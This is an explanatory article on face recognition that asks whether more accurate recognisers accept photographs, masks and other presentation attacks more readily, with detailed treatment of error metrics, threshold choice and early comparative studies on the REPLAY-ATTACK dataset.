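# Does vulnerability to presentation attacks grow with the accuracy of face recognition?

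## How face verification works and how it is attacked

Face recognition software compares images of faces to identify people. People unlock phones with it, and airports use it to check travellers against their documents. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2025) reports that it has become very accurate, with the best systems missing the right person in only 0.13% of searches through a gallery of 12.4 million in tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. But a photograph of a person also shows their face, and someone else can hold it up to the camera. Researchers call it a presentation attack when someone shows the camera a photo, a screen or a mask in order to pass as another person.

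Several research groups have reported that systems that recognise people better also accept pictures of them more readily. This may be because developers want software that recognises the same person in worse light, at another angle or ten years older, and a decent photograph might be just another change of that sort. Whether the pattern is real depends on what "better" means and on what each study compared, so this section first explains how face verification and attacks on it work.

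### From camera to decision

Face verification is a one-to-one check. A person claims an identity, for example by handing over a passport, and the system decides whether the face at the camera belongs to that identity. At enrolment, the system takes one or more images of the person and stores a compact description of each, called a template, as a reference. Later it makes the same kind of description from a new image, called the probe, and compares it with the reference.

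Before comparing faces, the software has to find them. A detector draws a box around each face in the picture and gives it a confidence score. The software then aligns the face. In the usual method, described in *The Elements of End-to-end Deep Face Recognition* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2020), it locates landmarks such as the eyes, nose and mouth and uses them to move the face into a standard position. Mohammadi, Bhattacharjee and Marcel (2017), in *Deeply Vulnerable*, used only the eyes, rotating and scaling each image until the line between the eye centres was horizontal and had a set length. An error in any of these steps makes the later comparison unreliable, for attackers as much as for honest users.

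A neural network then turns the aligned face into an embedding, a list of numbers that serves as the template. *UFPR-PEs* (2026), a benchmark of Brazilian faces, uses a typical current set-up. A network called ResNet50 takes a crop of 112 by 112 pixels, with pixel values rescaled from 0–255 to between −1 and 1, and reduces it to 512 numbers. No single number has an assigned meaning. Kim and colleagues note that embeddings mix whatever is visible, including scars, expression and signs of age, which makes it hard to tell afterwards what produced a match.

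To compare two embeddings, *a* and *b*, most systems compute their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{\sum_k a_k b_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k a_k^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k b_k^2}}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the products. The bottom is the product of their lengths when the lists are treated as arrows in space. Dividing by it means that only the arrows' directions affect the result, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For example, the embeddings (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) each have length 1, so their similarity is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. Real systems do the same calculation with hundreds of numbers. If the person enrolled with several images, the system can compare the probe with each and average the scores, as Mohammadi and colleagues did.

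The system accepts the claim if the score is at or above a threshold and rejects it otherwise. The system's operator chooses the threshold. Raising it means fewer strangers are wrongly accepted but more users are wrongly rejected.

Identification uses the same embeddings but involves no claimed identity. In a police search for an unknown face, for example, the software compares the probe with everyone in a gallery and ranks them by similarity, measured as cosine similarity in the experiments of *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* (2026). The argument about accuracy and attacks concerns verification, which an impersonator at a border gate faces because the attack targets one particular person's identity.

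### Generations of recognisers

Researchers have compared systems from quite different eras. Eigenfaces, from 1991, described a face as a weighted sum of standard images, and Fisherfaces, from 1997, chose the weights to separate people better. Both are linear subspace methods, and early systems of this kind needed controlled poses and lighting. Statistical models such as inter-session variability (ISV) modelling came next. In the 2010s, convolutional networks, which learn their own features from large collections of labelled faces, replaced these models. One of the first, DeepFace, reached 97.25% accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a test set of photographs from the web, and FaceNet reached 99.63%. Since about 2017, the leading networks have mostly been trained with margin losses, and some now use transformers, which process the image in patches, instead of convolutions.

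ISV deserves a closer look because several attack studies use it as their older comparison system. In the version that Mohammadi and colleagues tested, the software cuts the face into overlapping blocks of 12 by 12 pixels, summarises the coarse pattern of light and dark in each block, and fits a statistical model to the summaries. It then treats the description of image *j* of person *i* as a sum of three parts:

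$$\mu_{i,j} = m + u_{i,j} + d_i$$

Here *m* describes faces in general, *d* is what distinguishes this person, and *u* is what the session added: the pose, lighting and expression. Enrolment keeps *m* and *d* and discards *u*. The score for a probe measures how much better the person's model fits it than the general model does. Face recognition was already designed to ignore the circumstances of a picture before deep learning. ISV does this through an explicit term in its equation, whereas a deep network has to learn it from examples.

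Margin losses train a network to place images of one person closer together in the embedding space and to leave wider gaps between people. During training, each person has a direction in that space, and the network scores better when the angle θ between an image's embedding and the correct person's direction is smaller. ArcFace, a margin loss from 2018, replaces cos θ with cos(θ + *m*) for the correct person, where *m* is a fixed penalty. CosFace subtracts the penalty from cos θ instead. Both push embeddings closer to the correct direction than correct identification alone requires. AdaFace, from 2022, adjusts the penalty to the quality of the image, so that faces too blurred to recognize do less damage to training.

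### Genuine users, impostors and attacks

Three kinds of probe can reach a verification system.

| Probe | Face shown | Identity claimed | Right decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine user | Their own | Their own | Accept |
| Zero-effort impostor | Their own | Someone else's | Reject |
| Presentation attack | A likeness of the target | The target's | Reject |

A recogniser that correctly determines whether a face matches an identity makes the right decision in the top two rows. In the bottom row, it lets the attacker in because the face on the photograph is the target's.

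Ordinary accuracy figures leave out the attacks in the bottom row. A reported accuracy of 99.8% nearly always refers to the top two rows, which are bona fide presentations, in which people show their own faces without an artefact. *Biometrics systems under spoofing attack* (Hadid, Evans and colleagues, 2015) describes the traditional evaluation as including only genuine users and casual impostors, who make no effort to look like anyone else. The paper proposes adding attacks as a separate test.

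*Introduction to Presentation Attack Detection in Face Biometrics and Recent Advances* (Hernandez-Ortega, Fierrez and colleagues, 2021) sorts the common attacks into photos, videos and masks. A photo may be on paper or on a screen. A video adds movement such as blinking, and a mask adds depth. Make-up and face-swapped video fall outside these groups, as do morphs, which blend two people's faces into one image. The attacks also differ in how closely they match the target's appearance, which matters a good deal for the evidence. A photo or a video reproduces an actual image of the target, while make-up can only approximate the target's appearance, and masks vary in how close they get.

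Even a good likeness has to pass every stage of the pipeline. In *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems*, Ibsen, Ide and colleagues (2026) studied faces printed on T-shirts. For this attack to work, the detector must find the printed face and choose it over the wearer's real one, and the print's embedding must then score above the threshold against the target's template. A failure at the detection stage would protect the system, but it would not be evidence of how well the recogniser tells people apart.

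All these attacks happen in front of the camera. Hadid and colleagues distinguish them from indirect attacks, in which an intruder tampers with stored templates or with the data passing between modules. Encryption can help against tampering but not against a photograph, because the camera captures it just as it would a real face.

The usual defence is presentation attack detection (PAD), a component that judges whether the face presented to the camera is live or an artefact. It might check for blinking, depth, or the loss of fine texture that comes from photographing a photograph. Hadid and colleagues described two ways of combining PAD with a recogniser. The system can merge both scores into one decision, or run the two in series so that a probe has to pass both. They preferred the series arrangement because it reports an attack as an attack. PAD also makes errors, including mistaking honest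 users' faces for artefacts.

Evaluators treat PAD as a separate technology. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) measured the accuracy of PAD software submitted to a dedicated track of the testing programme at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST, the study covered 82 algorithms from 45 developers and nine types of attack. It also tested evasion, where people try not to look like themselves, which is a separate problem from impersonation.

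The split between the two components affects how to interpret almost any result in this field. A test of a bare recogniser measures how the embedding and the threshold respond to a likeness, while a test of a finished phone or border gate also measures whatever PAD its maker has added. A phone with a mediocre recogniser and good PAD could easily resist attacks better than one with an excellent recogniser and no PAD, but that would be very weak evidence about how accuracy affects vulnerability.

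### What "more sophisticated" can mean

People often say loosely that more sophisticated systems are easier to fool. "Sophisticated" could mean that the system makes fewer errors on bona fide faces, that its design is newer, or that its network has more parameters, which are the numbers set during training. All three have risen together over fifty years, but when two particular systems are compared, the one that is ahead in one respect is often not ahead in the others.

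Network size is the easiest property to separate from accuracy. According to figures that Mohammadi and colleagues collected, VGG-Face, a well-known early convolutional network, has almost 135 million parameters and scores 98.95% on LFW, while the newer LightCNN has about 12 million and scores 99.33%. Kim and colleagues report that MobileFaceNet, a network for mobile phones, is 60 times smaller than a standard large network but scores almost as well on LFW, at 99.55% against 99.83%.

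Newer designs are not always more accurate either. The survey by Kim and colleagues includes results on IJB-C, a harder benchmark of photos and video frames, where the score is the share of genuine comparisons accepted when the system lets in one impostor in 10,000. Trained with the AdaFace loss on the same images, a convolutional network with about 65 million parameters scores 97.39%, while a transformer, a newer design, with about 115 million parameters scores 97.14%. The gap is small, but ranking these two networks by age or size would put the less accurate one first.

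Which face recognition system is more accurate can depend on the benchmark. MagFace, a margin loss from 2021, scores slightly below the older ArcFace on IJB-C (95.81% against 96.03%) but slightly above it on a benchmark that pairs frontal with profile views (98.46% against 98.27%). Accuracy on LFW hardly distinguishes good networks any more, since their scores cluster above 99%.

Accuracy also depends on training data. In the same IJB-C results, the score of one network design, with the same loss and parameter count, rises from 97.22% to 97.58% and then to 97.82% as its training set grows from 4 million to 12 million to 42 million images. If a study compares two systems and finds the more accurate one easier to fool, the cause may therefore be the training data, and testing that would take more than two systems.

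### Three claims that need different evidence

Writers on this subject tend to treat three different claims as the same: that accurate systems are vulnerable, that vulnerability rises with accuracy, and that accuracy causes vulnerability.

The least controversial of the statements is that accurate systems are vulnerable. To show this, a researcher needs one good recogniser and a set of attacks that it accepts. George, Mostaani and colleagues (2019) wrote that face recognition was reaching human performance on many difficult datasets while most systems remained vulnerable to attack, and that a printed photo could be enough to fool an unprotected one. Hernandez-Ortega and colleagues add that, without presentation attack detection (PAD), most leading systems are fooled by tricks that an ordinary person would spot. These claims involve no comparison with less accurate systems, so they would still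 be true if bad recognisers accepted as many photographs as good ones.

Testing whether vulnerability rises with accuracy requires several systems, the same attacks on each, and thresholds chosen by the same rule. Mohammadi and colleagues traced the idea to TABULA RASA, a European research project on spoofing that had indicated a positive correlation between the two, and concluded that their own experiments with five systems confirmed it. Ibsen and colleagues, reviewing studies of printed photos and screens, also took the results to suggest that systems with better bona fide performance are "more prone" to attack. Five systems is a small sample, though, particularly when they differ in age, design and training data all at once. Including one very poor recogniser can also produce such a correlation, because a system that rejects half its genuine users will also reject many photographs of them.

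Showing that accuracy causes vulnerability would require changing a system's accuracy, keeping everything else the same, and finding that the rate of accepted attacks changed with it. A correlation across finished systems can't show this, because a third factor may affect both. The obvious candidate is training a network to disregard lighting, blur and differences between cameras, which could improve recognition and, separately, make a photograph look to the network like the person in it. If accuracy itself were the cause, developers could improve recognition only by giving up some security. If the two only share a cause, it may be possible to train a network that keeps its accuracy and still gives a photograph of someone a lower match score than the live person.

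## How vulnerability is measured, and how the threshold affects the result

Any face recogniser will reject every photograph presented to it if its threshold is strict enough, but it will also reject most of its users, and with a lenient threshold it will accept nearly all the photographs. Researchers comparing the vulnerability of two systems therefore have to set each system's threshold by some rule, and the choice of rule can make the difference between the systems large or small.

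### Error rates and their names

Genuine users, zero-effort impostors and presentation attacks each produce their own set of similarity scores. For a threshold τ, the error rates are:

$$\mathrm{FMR}(\tau)=\frac{\text{impostor scores at or above }\tau}{\text{all impostor scores}}$$

$$\mathrm{FNMR}(\tau)=\frac{\text{genuine scores below }\tau}{\text{all genuine scores}}$$

$$A(\tau)=\frac{\text{attack scores at or above }\tau}{\text{all attack scores}}$$

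The false match rate (FMR) is the share of zero-effort impostors who get in. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of genuine users whom the system turns away, and *A* is the attack acceptance rate. Raising the threshold lowers FMR and *A* and raises FNMR. Papers often condense the first two into the half total error rate:

$$\mathrm{HTER}(\tau)=\frac{\mathrm{FMR}(\tau)+\mathrm{FNMR}(\tau)}{2}$$

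HTER is the average of FMR and FNMR, so it does not include presentation attacks. Systems with very different error rates can also have the same HTER. A system with an FMR of 0.1% and an FNMR of 54% has an HTER of about 27%, as does a system with an FMR and FNMR of 27% each.

The attack acceptance rate has had several names. *Biometrics Evaluation under Spoofing Attacks* (Chingovska, Anjos and Marcel, 2014) calls it the spoof false acceptance rate. The 2017 edition of ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for such tests, uses the impostor attack presentation match rate (IAPMR), the share of attacks that match the target's reference (quoted in Scherhag, Nautsch and colleagues, *Biometric Systems under Morphing Attacks*, 2017). The current edition, *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (ISO/IEC, 2023), uses the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR),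 the share of attacks that the complete system accepts. The two rates are equal for a recogniser with no presentation attack detection (PAD) check, but they can differ in a finished product because a photograph may match the target and still fail that check.

HTER is a measure for recognisers only. The Czech edition of the standard, ISO/IEC's *Informační technologie* (2024), rules out averages of this kind for PAD components. In *Presentation Attack Detection* (2024), Busch, who convenes the responsible ISO/IEC working group, also advises against using HTER for PAD. Busch recommends holding the share of attacks that PAD misses at a fixed level and reporting how many honest presentations it then rejects.

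IAPMR and IAPAR each apply to one kind of attack at a time, such as photos printed in the same way. The ISO/IEC standard explains why with an example of two PAD systems facing ten kinds of attack. One detects 90% of attacks overall and the other 85%, but the first stops nine kinds completely and misses the tenth every time. An attacker who discovers the tenth kind can always get past that system. An average attack acceptance rate can mislead in the same way. According to the standard, PAD error rates for one set of artefacts also may not hold for another, and a more skilled tester may get more attacks through. For the same reasons, a 60% attack acceptance rate for one recogniser in one paper and a 90% rate for a different recogniser in another are very weak evidence about which is easier to fool, unless both papers used the same attacks.

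### Choosing the threshold before the attack

Most studies run the test in two parts. In the first, often called the licit scenario, researchers use only genuine users and zero-effort impostors to choose the threshold and measure FMR and FNMR. In the second, they keep that threshold and present the attacks. Mohammadi and colleagues tested each enrolled identity only with attacks depicting that person, since a photo of anyone else would be just another impostor attempt. The two parts can give very different results. In an illustrative example from Hadid and colleagues, a threshold that rejects about 6% of genuine users accepts under 10% of impostors but over 60% of attacks.

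The threshold has to be chosen using people who do not appear in the final test. A threshold chosen on the test set would fit chance features of that set, such as two people who happen to look alike, and the error rates would look lower than they will be for new users. Researchers therefore divide the people into a training set for building models, a development set for choosing the threshold and a test set for the results. Chingovska and colleagues point out that it is easy to break this rule by accident when comparing two systems' error curves. Reading each system's FNMR at a given FMR from its test-set curve amounts to choosing the threshold on the test data.

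There are two usual ways to choose. One is to take the threshold at which FMR and FNMR are as close as possible on the development set, which gives the equal error rate (EER):

$$\tau_{\mathrm{EER}}=\arg\min_{\tau}\,\bigl|\mathrm{FMR}(\tau)-\mathrm{FNMR}(\tau)\bigr|$$

The other way to set the threshold is to fix the FMR in advance, often at 0.1%, which accepts one impostor in a thousand. Gomez-Barrero, Rathgeb and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting the Vulnerability of Biometric Systems to Attacks*, trace the use of that figure in early tests with blended faces to guidelines from Frontex, the European Union's border agency. A fixed FMR is closer to what the operator of a border gate would want, because the operator has to decide what share of impostors to let through. Using the EER avoids that decision, which is convenient in papers that don't address a particular application.

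Small datasets make a fixed FMR hard to apply. The REPLAY-ATTACK dataset of photo and video attacks, which both Chingovska's and Mohammadi's groups used, has 15 people in its development set, with two ordinary videos each. Comparing every video with the other 14 people's references gives 30 × 14 = 420 impostor comparisons, so an FMR of 0.1% would correspond to 0.42 false matches. Using many frames from each video raises the count, but frames taken moments apart are nearly identical.

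### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose that impostor, attack and genuine scores all follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, and that impostor scores average 0. An FMR of 0.1% then requires a threshold of 3.09. In a weak system, genuine scores average 3 and attack scores 2.5. In a strong system, genuine scores average 8 and attack scores 6.67. In both, the average attack score lies five-sixths of the way from the average impostor score to the average genuine score, so the photograph is equally good relative to each system's scale.

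If Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *x*, and the genuine and attack scores average *g* and *a*, then

$$\mathrm{FNMR}=\Phi(\tau-g),\qquad A=1-\Phi(\tau-a)$$

For the weak system, FNMR is Φ(0.09), about 54%, and the attack acceptance rate is 1 − Φ(0.59), about 28%. For the strong system, FNMR is Φ(−4.91), less than one in a million, and the attack acceptance rate is 1 − Φ(−3.58), or 99.98%. The weak system rejects more than half of the people in the photographs when they come in person, so it also rejects most of the photographs. This is not useful resistance to attack, though a chart of the two systems would seem to show vulnerability clearly rising with accuracy.

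Other thresholds give quite different results for the same two systems. The last column divides attack acceptance by genuine acceptance.

| System | How the threshold is set | Threshold | FMR | FNMR | Attack acceptance | Attack ÷ genuine acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | FMR of 0.1% | 3.09 | 0.1% | 54% | 28% | 0.60 |
| Strong | FMR of 0.1% | 3.09 | 0.1% | near 0 | near 100% | 1.00 |
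| Weak | Equal error rate | 1.50 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 84% | 0.90 |
| Strong | Equal error rate | 4.00 | 0.003% | 0.003% | 99.6% | 1.00 |
| Strong | Same FNMR as the weak system in the top row | 8.09 | near 0 | 54% | 8% | 0.17 |

At the equal error rate, the gap in attack acceptance shrinks from 72 percentage points to about 16. In the bottom row, the strong system's threshold is strict enough that it rejects as many genuine users as the weak system did at first. It then accepts 8% of attacks, compared with the weak system's 28%. The strong system is better at telling a photograph from the person. Its attack scores average 1.33 below its genuine scores, compared with 0.5 in the weak system. A threshold of 3.09 is far below both groups of scores, so it does not separate them.

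The example assumes that an attack keeps its relative position as the recogniser improves, and only experiments can show whether real attacks do. Gomez-Barrero and colleagues made a similar assumption to predict how often attacks with blended faces would succeed. They placed the expected attack score midway between the two contributors' similarity to each other and the average genuine score. Even a much poorer likeness would produce the same pattern as in the example. If the attack scores lay halfway between the impostor and genuine averages, the weak system would accept about 6% of attacks at the 0.1% FMR threshold and the strong one 82%.

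The threshold also makes a large difference with real software. *Detection of Makeup Presentation Attacks based on Deep Face Representations* (Rathgeb, Drozdowski and Busch, 2020) tested one commercial recogniser with 428 attempts by people wearing make-up to look like someone else. The system accepted none of them at an FMR of 0.001%, 2.1% at 0.01%, 6.3% at 0.1% and about 17% at 1%. Only the threshold changed between these results. The strictest setting also rejected about one genuine user in sixteen (an FNMR of 6.3%), whereas FNMR was 0.03% at an FMR of 0.1%.

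### Allowing for rejected users

Since 2023, the ISO/IEC standard has included a measure that counts rejected users as well as accepted attacks. It is called the relative impostor attack presentation accept rate (RIAPAR):

$$\mathrm{RIAPAR}(\tau)=\mathrm{IAPAR}(\tau)+\mathrm{FRR}(\tau)$$

FRR is the false reject rate, which for a recogniser on its own amounts to FNMR. In an ISO/IEC example, a badly set threshold stops every attack, which would be a perfect result if only attack acceptance were measured, but it also rejects 65% of genuine users, for a RIAPAR of 65%. A more acceptable threshold lets in 41% of attacks and rejects 1% of genuine users, for a RIAPAR of 42%.

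The idea came from Scherhag and colleagues, who wanted a measure less dependent on the threshold than IAPMR. They compared attack acceptance with genuine acceptance by subtraction:

$$1+\bigl(\mathrm{IAPMR}-(1-\mathrm{FNMR})\bigr)=\mathrm{IAPMR}+\mathrm{FNMR}$$

In the worked example, with FMR at 0.1%, this sum is 81% for the weak system and 100% for the strong one, a much smaller gap than the one between 28% and 100%. But very different systems can have the same sum. In one of Scherhag's examples, the system rejects every attack and 55% of genuine users, so it scores 55%. A system that accepted 55% of attacks and rejected no genuine users would score the same.

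Division gives a number that is easier to interpret:

$$R(\tau)=\frac{A(\tau)}{1-\mathrm{FNMR}(\tau)}$$

This ratio is how often a system accepts a likeness relative to how often it accepts the real person. In the example, with FMR at 0.1%, the ratio is 0.60 for the weak system and 1.00 for the strong one. The strong system accepts 3.6 times as many attacks, but its ratio is only 1.7 times as high. Much of the apparent difference in vulnerability therefore arose because the weak system failed to recognise its own users.

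The ratio is a fairer comparison than attack acceptance alone, but it is not a complete correction. It still depends on the threshold, as the strong system's fall from 1.00 to 0.17 in the table shows. When genuine acceptance is very low, the ratio is unreliable because its denominator is small and uncertain. When genuine acceptance is close to 100%, as with most modern networks on easy images, the ratio is practically the same as the attack acceptance rate, so it adds nothing. The ratio also doesn't show the absolute risk. A system that accepts 5% of attacks and 10% of genuine users has the same ratio as one that accepts 50% and 100%, even though the second accepts attacks ten times as often.

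The genuine and attack images should also be taken under similar conditions. Rathgeb and colleagues had to take genuine comparisons from another image collection because the genuine pairs in the make-up set varied too little to be realistic. A ratio calculated from such data would partly reflect the difference between the two collections.

### Letting attacks influence the threshold

Chingovska and colleagues argue that the two-part test is unfair because it judges how well a system keeps out attacks using a threshold chosen only to keep out impostors, which is biased towards that task. Choosing a second threshold for attacks would not solve this, because a working system has only one. Pooling impostors and attacks to choose a single threshold does not work well either. A database with *N* people and *M* samples of each yields *N*(*N* − 1)*M* impostor comparisons, but only *NM* attack comparisons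 if there is one attack for each genuine sample. With 50 people, impostor comparisons would outnumber attack comparisons by 49 to 1 and practically decide the threshold.

Their alternative, the Expected Performance and Spoofability framework, gives attacks an explicit weight ω between 0 and 1:

$$\mathrm{FMR}_{\omega}=\omega A+(1-\omega)\,\mathrm{FMR}$$

Setting ω to 0 ignores attacks, as the usual test does when it chooses a threshold. Setting it to 1 treats every illegitimate attempt as an attack. A supervised airport gate might justify a low value and an unattended phone a higher one. A second weight, β, sets the importance of wrong acceptances against wrong rejections. On the development set, the evaluator finds the threshold that minimises

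$$\bigl|\beta\,\mathrm{FMR}_{\omega}-(1-\beta)\,\mathrm{FNMR}\bigr|$$

and then uses it on the test set to calculate a weighted error:

$$\mathrm{WER}_{\omega,\beta}=\beta\,\mathrm{FMR}_{\omega}+(1-\beta)\,\mathrm{FNMR}$$

With β at 0.5, this is the half total error rate, with accepted attacks counted among the wrong acceptances. Repeating the calculation for every ω gives a curve for each system, and a second curve can show the attack acceptance rate at the same thresholds. An evaluator can then see which system does better over the range of ω that suits the application. If a single number is needed, the area under the error curve gives the average error over all values of ω.

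Changing ω can reverse the ranking of systems by vulnerability. Chingovska and colleagues compared four recognisers that predate deep learning on REPLAY-ATTACK. When ω was close to 0, a system called GJet, which compares local image features at points on a grid, was the most vulnerable and accepted 95% of attacks. At larger values of ω, it accepted the fewest attacks and had the lowest combined error. The ranking also reverses in the worked example. With β at 0.5, raising ω from 0 to 1 moves the weak system's threshold from 1.50 to 2.75 and the strong system's from 4.00 to 7.33. The weak system then accepts 40% of attacks and rejects 40% of its genuine users, while both rates are 25% for the strong system.

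Those rejection rates would be too high for a real gate. The measured systems had a similar problem, with the combined error of some of the four recognisers reaching about 25% as ω rose. Moving the threshold is therefore a poor defence on its own, though it can show that one recogniser separates photographs from people better than another. The framework also requires attack samples in the development set, and a threshold tuned on printed photos may be wrong for masks. The operator must also guess ω unless they know how often attacks will occur.

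## The first comparisons, before deep learning

Mohammadi and colleagues took the idea that better face recognisers are easier to fool from TABULA RASA (Trusted Biometrics under Spoofing Attacks), a European Union research project that ran from 2010 to 2014. "Spoofing" was then the usual word for presentation attacks. CORDIS, the EU's database of the research it funds, gives the example of fooling a fingerprint reader with an artificial finger. The project also covered faces, voices, irises, veins, gait and electrical signals from the brain and heart, so comparing face recognisers with one another was at most a small part of it.

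### What the project reported

Mohammadi and colleagues cited only the project's website for the correlation, without naming a report or dataset. One of them, Sébastien Marcel, had co-written several of the project's studies, so they may have had particular results in mind.

Project members made weaker claims in their summaries of the work. In *Face Biometrics under Spoofing Attacks* (2014), Hadid concluded that most kinds of biometric system were vulnerable, to varying degrees. A year later, Hadid and colleagues wrote that every kind they had studied was vulnerable unless it had a suitable countermeasure. Neither summary links a face recogniser's vulnerability to its accuracy.

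Hadid and colleagues come closest to such a link in a remark comparing fingerprints with gait, the way a person walks. Gait recognition resisted attacks better, although fingerprint recognition is generally more accurate when nobody is attacking. This fits the pattern, but the two technologies differ in much more than accuracy. An attacker can copy a fingerprint with a mould, but must learn to walk like someone else to copy their gait.

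The project's plan was also poorly suited to finding a correlation among face recognisers. The partners first measured how well each technology worked on ordinary data, so that they could later measure how much worse it did under attack. Hadid, Kose and colleagues (2011) reported these first results for faces, irises and fingerprints in *Evaluation of baseline ICAO biometric systems*. (ICAO is the UN aviation agency, which sets standards for passports.) They tested one recogniser each for ordinary face images, 3D face scans and multispectral face images. Only fingerprints had two recognisers.

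Project members' measure of vulnerability may also have favoured a correlation. Hadid and colleagues defined vulnerability as the attack acceptance rate minus the false match rate (FMR), with both taken at the threshold that rejects a given share of genuine users. If two recognisers each accept 90% of attacks, but one also accepts 20% of zero-effort impostors and the other accepts none, their vulnerabilities are 70 and 90 percentage points. The more accurate recogniser counts as more vulnerable even though it accepts no more attacks. The subtraction makes sense for measuring what an attacker gains by using a photograph, but it biases a test of whether accuracy and vulnerability rise together, because a lower FMR raises both measures.

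The idea may also have come from *Spoofing Face Recognition with 3D Masks* (Erdogmus and Marcel, 2014). Idiap, the Swiss institute where Marcel works, lists the paper in its *Publications of project TABULA RASA*. Erdogmus and Marcel compared several kinds of recogniser, for ordinary images, depth data and 3D scans, but they attacked them with masks rather than photos.

### One recogniser with and without attacks

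The project's recogniser for ordinary face images was a Gaussian mixture model (GMM), the method that inter-session variability (ISV) modelling extends with its session term. In the 2011 tests, the software scaled each face to 64 by 80 pixels and cut it into overlapping blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, moving one pixel at a time, which gives 4,161 blocks. It described the coarse pattern of light and dark in each block with 27 numbers. A mixture of 512 bell-shaped distributions then modelled how those numbers vary across faces in general. To enrol a person, the software shifted the centres of these distributions towards the person's own blocks. The score for a probe *x* was the difference between two log-likelihoods:

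$$h(x)=\ln p(x\mid \text{this person})-\ln p(x\mid \text{faces in general})$$

Hadid, Kose and colleagues tested the GMM on MOBIO, which contains recordings of 150 people, made mostly on mobile phones over about two years with no control of lighting or pose. The equal error rate was around 12.5% for men and 17.5% for women. On the REPLAY-ATTACK dataset, Hadid found that a recogniser of the same design had an equal error rate of 0%. The 50 people in REPLAY-ATTACK sat in front of a laptop's webcam in one of two lighting set-ups. This is a far easier test, so the 0% error rate reflects the dataset at least as much as the recogniser.

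REPLAY-ATTACK also includes 20 attack videos for each person, in which the webcam films a printed photo, or a photo or video on a phone or tablet. With the threshold set to reject 0.1% of genuine users, Hadid's recogniser accepted no zero-effort impostors but more than 80% of attacks. Attack scores overlapped with those of genuine users, and the recogniser accepted a high proportion of attacks across the whole range of thresholds.

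Hadid and colleagues used the same design and dataset for their case study and added presentation attack detection (PAD). Their detector was based on the loss of fine skin texture. With the recogniser's threshold set to reject 1% of genuine users, the detector cut attack acceptance from 80% to just over 5%, but it also misclassified between 1% and 5% of genuine attempts as attacks, depending on its setting.

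Both studies are good evidence that an accurate recogniser can be vulnerable, but they cover only one design, so they cannot show that vulnerability rises with accuracy.

### Four recognisers facing the same attacks

Chingovska and colleagues did compare four face recognisers, again on REPLAY-ATTACK. Two were the GMM and ISV, and the other two used Gabor filters, which respond to stripes of a particular width and direction. LGBPHS (Local Gabor Binary Pattern Histogram Sequences) filters the image, records whether the points around each pixel are lighter or darker than it, and counts the resulting patterns. GJet stores the filters' responses at points on a rectangular grid and compares two faces point by point.

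The researchers set each system's threshold at the equal error rate on the development set. They then measured errors on the test set, which has 20 people, 80 genuine videos and 400 attack videos. The table lists the systems from most to least accurate by HTER, the average of FMR and FNMR.

| System | FMR | FNMR | HTER | Attack acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISV | 0.00% | 0.17% | 0.08% | 92.6% |
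| GMM | 0.05% | 0.24% | 0.14% | 91.5% |
| GJet | 0.28% | 0.24% | 0.26% | 95.0% |
| LGBPHS | 1.47% | 2.13% | 1.8% | 88.5% |

All four systems were accurate, and all accepted roughly nine attacks in ten. Chingovska and colleagues explain the high acceptance rate by comparing the attacks' scores with those of impostors and genuine users. They call an attack "insufficient" if it scores no better than an ordinary impostor, "sub-optimal" if it scores between impostors and genuine users, "optimal" if it scores like a genuine user, and "super-optimal" if it scores higher still. The attacks in REPLAY-ATTACK were sub-optimal to optimal. The thresholds lay in the wide gap between impostor and genuine scores, so most attacks scored above them.

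The systems rank differently by accuracy and by vulnerability. ISV was the most accurate, but GJet, third in accuracy, accepted the most attacks. Only LGBPHS holds the same place in both rankings, which is last. The rank correlation is 0.4, but nine of the 24 possible orders of four systems would give a correlation at least that high, so this much agreement could easily be chance.

The pattern looks stronger with the actual percentages than with ranks, but only because of LGBPHS. Across all four systems, the correlation between HTER and attack acceptance is −0.80, meaning that systems with fewer errors tended to accept more attacks. Removing LGBPHS reverses the correlation to +0.80, so the pattern is very weak evidence of a general rule.

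Some of LGBPHS's apparent resistance comes from rejecting more genuine users than the other systems did. Dividing attack acceptance by genuine acceptance gives about 90% for LGBPHS and 95% for GJet, which narrows the gap between them from 6.5 to 4.8 percentage points but doesn't change the order of the four systems. The comparison also depends on the threshold. LGBPHS had the highest FMR in the test, so a stricter rule, such as an FMR of 0.1% for every system, would have lowered its attack acceptance further and made the correlation look stronger. However, giving attacks more weight when setting the threshold made GJet the least vulnerable.

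### How much four systems can show

The differences between these systems are small for a test on 20 people. Each person accounts for 20 of the 400 attack videos, or 5%. If one person's pictures were badly lit and a recogniser rejected all of them, its attack acceptance would drop by up to 5 points, more than twice the gap between GJet and ISV. The 400 videos are therefore much less informative than attacks on 400 different people would be.

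The accuracy figures for the three best systems are just as hard to tell apart. One genuine video out of 80 is 1.25%, so an FNMR of 0.17% or 0.24% must come from counting frames or other parts of videos. The difference between those two rates is a small fraction of one video. REPLAY-ATTACK was too easy for good recognisers to be ranked by their accuracy on it. A harder collection such as MOBIO would have separated them better, but the project's 2011 evaluation used it only for a test without attacks.

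The details of building and tuning a recogniser seem to matter as much as the choice between these four methods. Hadid reported that about 80% of REPLAY-ATTACK's attacks fooled the GMM at an FNMR of 0.1%, while Chingovska and colleagues reported 91.5% for their GMM at an FNMR of 0.24%. This gap is wider than the one between the best and worst of the four systems. A higher FNMR normally goes with a stricter threshold and fewer accepted attacks, so the thresholds alone would suggest a lower figure for the second GMM.

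Comparing systems that work in similar ways gives slightly more support to the idea that vulnerability rises with accuracy. ISV differs from the GMM mainly in its session term. It had the lower HTER and accepted 1.1 percentage points more of the attacks. GJet and LGBPHS both use Gabor filters, and GJet, the more accurate of the two, accepted 6.5 percentage points more.

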